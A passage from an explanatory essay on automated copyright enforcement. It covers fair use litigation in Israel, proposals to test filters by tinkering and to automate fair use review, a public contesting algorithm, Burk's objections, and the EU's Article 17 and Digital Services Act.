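Stricter liability for hosts would probably get more of this material removed, but it would also give hosts more reason to obey false complaints about photographs. Keller and Leerssen note that policymakers around the world have called for laws that make platforms do more against illegal and even merely "harmful" content. The Israeli results suggest that the amount removed is a poor measure of whether such laws succeed, since a site can remove more and still be wrong about most of what it removes.

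### Fair use in court

The larger study also counted lawsuits to see whether courts gave fair use more attention than platforms did. Rights holders filed 687 copyright suits in Israel from 2010 to 2013. About 40% of them, or roughly six a month, at least partly concerned the internet. Google's Transparency Report shows 7,091 removal requests for Israeli addresses between July 2011 and December 2013, or about 236 a month.

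The gap is large, but its exact size means little. The Lumen sample alone contains 9,890 requests from six of those months, so the figures from the two sources must measure different things, possibly because a single request to Google can list many addresses. Many of the requests may also have had nothing to do with copyright.

Defendants raised fair use in only 11% of the online suits, or around 30 cases if the percentage covers all of them. Elkin-Koren found this surprising. Israel had recently adopted an open-ended fair use rule, and one would expect a defendant with no defence to settle. But rights holders choose whom to sue and presumably avoid people with a good fair use argument. Defendants can also deny that the plaintiff owns the work or that they copied it.

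Fair use was already rare in court, as the 11% figure shows, which complicates the claim that the move from courts to platforms pushed it aside. But its influence was growing. Israeli courts issued about 48 rulings on fair use between 2008 and 2015, compared with roughly 30 on the older fair dealing rule in the previous sixty years, though part of that increase reflects a general rise in litigation. A defendant who raised fair use could at least argue it before a judge.

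Most of the suits ended in settlements rather than rulings. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren say the settlements often reflected the unequal power of the two sides, but they still prefer courts to algorithmic removal. Rights holders had good reason to disagree, since lawsuits were slow and expensive, and courts granted them considerably smaller remedies than they had asked for.

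## The proposed remedies and the response to them

Sending every dispute back to court was unrealistic at this scale, so Perel and Elkin-Koren looked for other remedies. In their 2017 essay, they proposed that the public test enforcement systems directly. Elkin-Koren later proposed changes to the systems, sometimes in work written with Perel.

### Testing instead of disclosure

Disclosure can overwhelm its readers and go out of date as the software learns, so Perel and Elkin-Koren propose tinkering instead, a term they take from the computer scientist Edward Felten.

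If a platform says it blocks clips containing more than thirty seconds of a song, a researcher can test this by uploading two otherwise identical clips, one with twenty-five seconds of the song and one with thirty-five. She does not need the code or the platform's cooperation, and the platform does not choose which cases she sees. One of the essay's precedents is a study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who posted on Chinese social media sites to learn how the censors worked.

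Ordinary users tinker too. The makers of an online guide to filmmaking spent about a week privately uploading clips to YouTube to find out what Content ID flagged. They used the results to choose clip lengths and even a sound mix that would get past it. They learned a lot about the filter, but YouTube did not have to justify anything, and a pirate could have run the same test. Tinkering contributes to accountability only if someone publishes the results and others can act on them.

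Test results can also become outdated when the code changes, because they describe how the system treated particular uploads on a particular day. But repeating a test is usually easier than obtaining and rereading the code.

The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) is also sceptical of public disclosure, but favours official inspection. It argues that publishing operating criteria shifts enforcement from regulators to people who are not accountable for the outcome. It calls for independent auditors with authority to inspect proprietary models, compulsory reporting of adverse outcomes, and legal ways for individuals to challenge decisions. An auditor could examine videos that a filter blocked at upload, which an outside tester never sees. But auditors need a law that gives them access, while researchers can tinker without new legislation if tinkering is already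 legal.

### How far US law protects the tester

Samuelson explains in *Freedom to Tinker* that people have long been free to tinker with things as long as they did not harm others, mostly without a formal legal right to do so. A copyright filter is a harder case because it runs on someone else's computers. The 2017 essay identifies risks from intrusion law, the ban on circumvention and platforms' terms of use, as well as from the test material itself. To find out whether a site catches infringement, a researcher has to upload something infringing, which copies the owner's work and may publicly display or perform it. If the owner gave permission, the upload would no longer infringe, but a filter that only compares fingerprints would react in the same way.

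According to Copyright Evidence, the essay makes no explicit policy recommendations. But IPKat reported that, at a conference in Tilburg in May 2017, Perel called for a safe harbour for research.

US courts have since reduced one of the risks. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academics wanted to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination by submitting false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal district court ruled in 2020 that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer intrusion. The court therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the research.

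The Supreme Court narrowed the same Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. According to *Cfaa Dmca and Security Research* (2021), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, read this to mean that breaking terms about the purpose of access is not a crime. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

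Neither ruling created a research safe harbour. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, still list copyright, the circumvention ban and contract law as legal risks alongside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A platform can also close a researcher's account without suing. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) identifies a further risk for studies that use deception, and warns that the usual ways of managing the other risks do not address it.

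The hardest part of the Israeli experiment to repeat in the United States would probably be the takedown complaint, which needs the copyright owner's authority. A researcher who made the test video herself would have that authority, but she would still be alleging an infringement she had arranged.

### Fair use by design

In *Fair Use by Design*, Elkin-Koren (2017) accepts that the *Lenz* ruling creates a practical problem for rights holders. Notice and takedown might become unworkable if thousands of workers had to consider fair use separately for each notice. She proposes automating the fair use review as well. Her model is privacy by design, the principle in European data protection law that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start.

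A rights holder would run the program after its search software found a match and before it sent a notice. The program would use the matched material, information about the uploader and the use, and patterns from past court decisions to estimate the probability that the use is fair. A probability near 100% would stop the notice, one near zero would allow it to be sent, and people would review the unclear cases. A platform could presumably run a similar check before blocking an upload.

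Elkin-Koren suggests some simple signals. An address ending in ".edu" might indicate educational use, advertisements might indicate commercial use, and similarity below 10% might raise the score. Her own example shows how tricky these signals are. A 24-minute lecture on copyright by the Harvard law professor William Fisher was taken down after a claim by Sony Music. It included about 45 seconds of a song and 15 seconds of a cover version, together about 4% of the lecture. But 45 seconds would be a quarter of a three-minute song, and the statutory test concerns how much of the original the user took. Whether the lecture passed the 10% test would depend on which of these the programmer measured.

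She considers machine learning more promising, since it could find patterns in decided cases without a programmer defining each factor. However, there are few cases to learn from. One of the studies she proposes to build on covers just over 300 reported cases, and another, by Sag, covers more than 280. These are also disputes that people thought worth litigating, unlike disputes over typical YouTube clips.

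Sag found that defendants were less likely to win on fair use against a corporation than against an individual. A program trained on those cases could learn to give a clip a lower score because a company had complained about it. Such scores might predict judgments quite well, but who owns the work is not one of the four fair use factors.

Under this proposal, courts would decide whether a program was reliable enough instead of whether each use was fair. They might do this by comparing the program's results with their own decisions and setting an acceptable error rate. They would also have to choose the score at which a rights holder can believe in good faith that a use is not fair. Elkin-Koren asks what should happen at scores of 34% or 69%, and leaves the answer to the courts.

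This approach disadvantages the uploader whose case the program gets wrong. Elkin-Koren suggests that using a reasonable program could establish the rights holder's good faith even if a court later found the use fair. The uploader could still send a counter-notice, but would have little chance of winning damages. Human review would catch some errors, but even if only 1% of YouTube's Content ID claims were unclear, reviewers would have to consider about 69,000 a day.

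### Burk's objection

Dan Burk and Julie Cohen argued in 2001 that coding fair use into copy-protection software would require "both a bewildering degree of complexity and an impossible level of prescience." Elkin-Koren replies that with machine learning, programmers no longer have to foresee every fair use and can retrain the system as courts issue new rulings. This seems a good answer to the point about prescience, if there are enough rulings to learn from.

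Burk has since made another objection, which better machine learning would not remove. He accepts that software might find patterns in fair use decisions, but thinks people would come to treat its output as the law. The designers' choices about what to include would then determine what fair use means in practice. He expects those designers to work for copyright owners or platforms, since users are unlikely to have the money to build such a system.

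His evidence is a set of guidelines on classroom photocopying that educators and publishers negotiated when Congress revised the Copyright Act in 1976. For example, they let a teacher copy a complete poem of fewer than 250 words. Congress never enacted them, and the statute may allow much more. Employers still told their staff to stay within the limits, and some courts used them as a guide to what was fair.

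Elkin-Koren compares a fair use score with the software already in use, which often misjudges infringement, and concludes that the score could be "a partial fix." Burk has considered the argument that a crude version of fair use is better than none and has become increasingly wary of it.

The fact that filmmakers edited their work to avoid triggering Content ID suggests that he is right about people adapting to software. But Content ID made no allowance for fair use, so keeping fair use out of the code had not protected it from this effect. The photocopying guidelines are a good reason not to let a score decide whether a use is fair, but a weaker reason not to use one to pause a removal until a person has reviewed it. Elkin-Koren's proposal would allow both uses of a score.

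Yu's symposium article *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?* (2020) also takes up the question. Elkin-Koren and Perel later cited it alongside her work as an example of regulating content moderation through design.

### A public system to check the filter

A rights holder that runs the fair use program is checking its own complaints. Elkin-Koren's next proposal would have someone else check them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Contesting Algorithms*, a summary of a talk she gave at Harvard in October 2019, describes the problem as software that pursues a single goal, such as removing whatever rights holders define as infringing, and neglects fair use. Her article *Contesting algorithms* (2020) proposes a public AI system as an adversary to such software.

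Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design*, published in 2023, explain how this would work:

1. The platform's filter flags an upload for removal.
2. A separate public system judges the upload against norms supplied by independent bodies, such as civil society organisations or the courts.
3. If the public system agrees with the filter, the platform removes the upload.
4. If it disagrees, the upload stays until the conflict is resolved, either by comparing the two systems' scores or through human review.
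5. Both systems learn from the result.

One of their examples is a New York University video in which copyright experts explained how to analyse songs for similarity. Content ID flagged it, presumably because it contained too much of a song. A public system trained to recognise educational uses might have produced a different result before the platform acted on the video. Over many cases, such conflicting results would also reveal where a platform's rules differ from other people's idea of fair use, which the totals in transparency reports cannot show.

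Somebody would have to choose the independent bodies and pay for their system, and its operators could be biased or make mistakes. If the two systems were trained on similar data, they might make the same errors. Resolving conflicts by comparing scores would be fast, but it would give the uploader two numbers without explaining the decision.

The check also applies only to removals, so it would not help an uploader who loses the advertising revenue from a lawful video to a Content ID claim.

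Elkin-Koren and Perel's other proposal, first made in 2020, is to separate a platform's functions. The platform would keep its own software for recommending posts, targeting advertisements and enforcing its house rules. Independent outside algorithms would take over finding and removing unlawful material. They would check uploads only for whether the law prohibits them, without using the labels and user profiles the platform built for advertising.

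This would make it clearer whether a removal is legal enforcement or a business decision. But a platform could avoid the outside system by attributing a copyright removal to a breach of its terms of use. Content ID, which goes beyond what the law requires, might not be covered by the system at all. And if many platforms relied on the same system, one mistake could remove a lawful video from all of them.

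The 2023 article also supports both designs for a broader reason, which is that people should be able to challenge a platform's rules as well as its individual decisions. For example, Instagram removed a history graduate's mock news report about Hitler becoming Nazi party leader in 1921, and rejected the graduate's appeal. A successful appeal would have restored the post, but the public would still not have learned or debated the rule behind the removal. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest that lawmakers could make a platform's immunity conditional on allowing challenges to its rules, or fine platforms that do not allow them.

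They argue that a duty to use such a procedure is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law dictating which speech to allow. That is probably true, but a platform that must postpone a removal could object to temporarily carrying material it wants to drop.

### Rights holders and Article 17

Rights holders complain instead that the system leaves too much infringing material online. They report one copy and another appears, so they have to keep searching at their own expense. The US Copyright Office largely agreed in 2020, concluding that the balance Congress intended in section 512 had been "tilted askew". In the Israeli experiment, many sites left infringing material up, which lends some support to this view.

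Their preferred remedy is "notice and staydown", which Husovec discusses in *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2018). Under this model, a platform that receives a notice must remove the work and prevent it from reappearing, which in practice requires a filter. Sag notes that automated enforcement can reduce the harm from infringement and may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content. For instance, a rights holder who can collect advertising revenue from a fan video has less reason to remove it.

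Elkin-Koren does not dispute that rights holders need fast enforcement, and she presents fair use by design partly as a way to preserve it. Her contesting algorithm offers them much less, because it can delay a removal but never cause one. That delay would matter a great deal for a live football match.

The European Union gave rights holders much of what they wanted in Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive. Large sites that make money from organising and promoting users' uploads are liable for unlicensed works unless they have made "best efforts" to do three things:

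- obtain a licence
- keep out works that rights holders have identified to them
- remove works promptly after a notice and stop them from returning

Under the same article, these measures must not block lawful uploads. Users can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and a person must review any complaint about a removal. Poland challenged the filtering duty before the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld it in 2022. But the court said a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would violate freedom of expression.

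Article 17 therefore requires platforms to respect users' exceptions, as Elkin-Koren wanted, but does not specify how a filter should recognise a parody. Germany's implementing law, in force since August 2021, does so indirectly by presuming that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and either takes very little or carries the user's statement that the use is permitted. A video excerpt counts as very little if it lasts up to fifteen seconds and the upload earns no more than insignificant income. The platform must normally leave such an upload online while it handles a complaint.

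This is the closest any of these laws comes to fair use by design, though the resemblance does not show that German legislators used Elkin-Koren's work. It also raises Burk's concern about the photocopying guidelines, because fifteen seconds is easy to program and to mistake for the limit of what the law allows. Fisher's 45 seconds of music would exceed that length, so he would have to declare his use lawful.

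### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, covers copyright removals and other moderation. A platform must give the uploader reasons for a removal and say whether it used automation. Except on the smallest platforms, the uploader can then complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform may not decide the complaint by software alone, and the outside body's decision is not binding.

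These rights would have changed what the Haifa researchers saw on most of the Israeli image sites, which removed material without telling the uploader. But the rights apply after a removal, one case at a time, and the Act does not require a second system to examine an upload before the platform takes it down.

The Act goes further on access for researchers. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, and must let a wider group study data that is already public. *Outside the Black Box* (Leerssen, 2024) connects the Act with a move from algorithmic transparency towards "platform observability". This partly resembles the 2017 essay's preference for watching what a system does over reading its code.

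The rules that let approved researchers request non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Days earlier, the European Commission had announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, a contractual barrier of the kind Perel and Elkin-Koren had described eight years earlier.

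A right to data is still different from a right to tinker. An approved researcher might learn which videos a platform removed, but would then have to work out which removals were mistakes, as the American researchers did with their sample of notices. The Act does not expressly protect someone who uploads a test video and sends a false complaint about it. It also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, so a researcher who ran such tests too often could lose the ability to complain.
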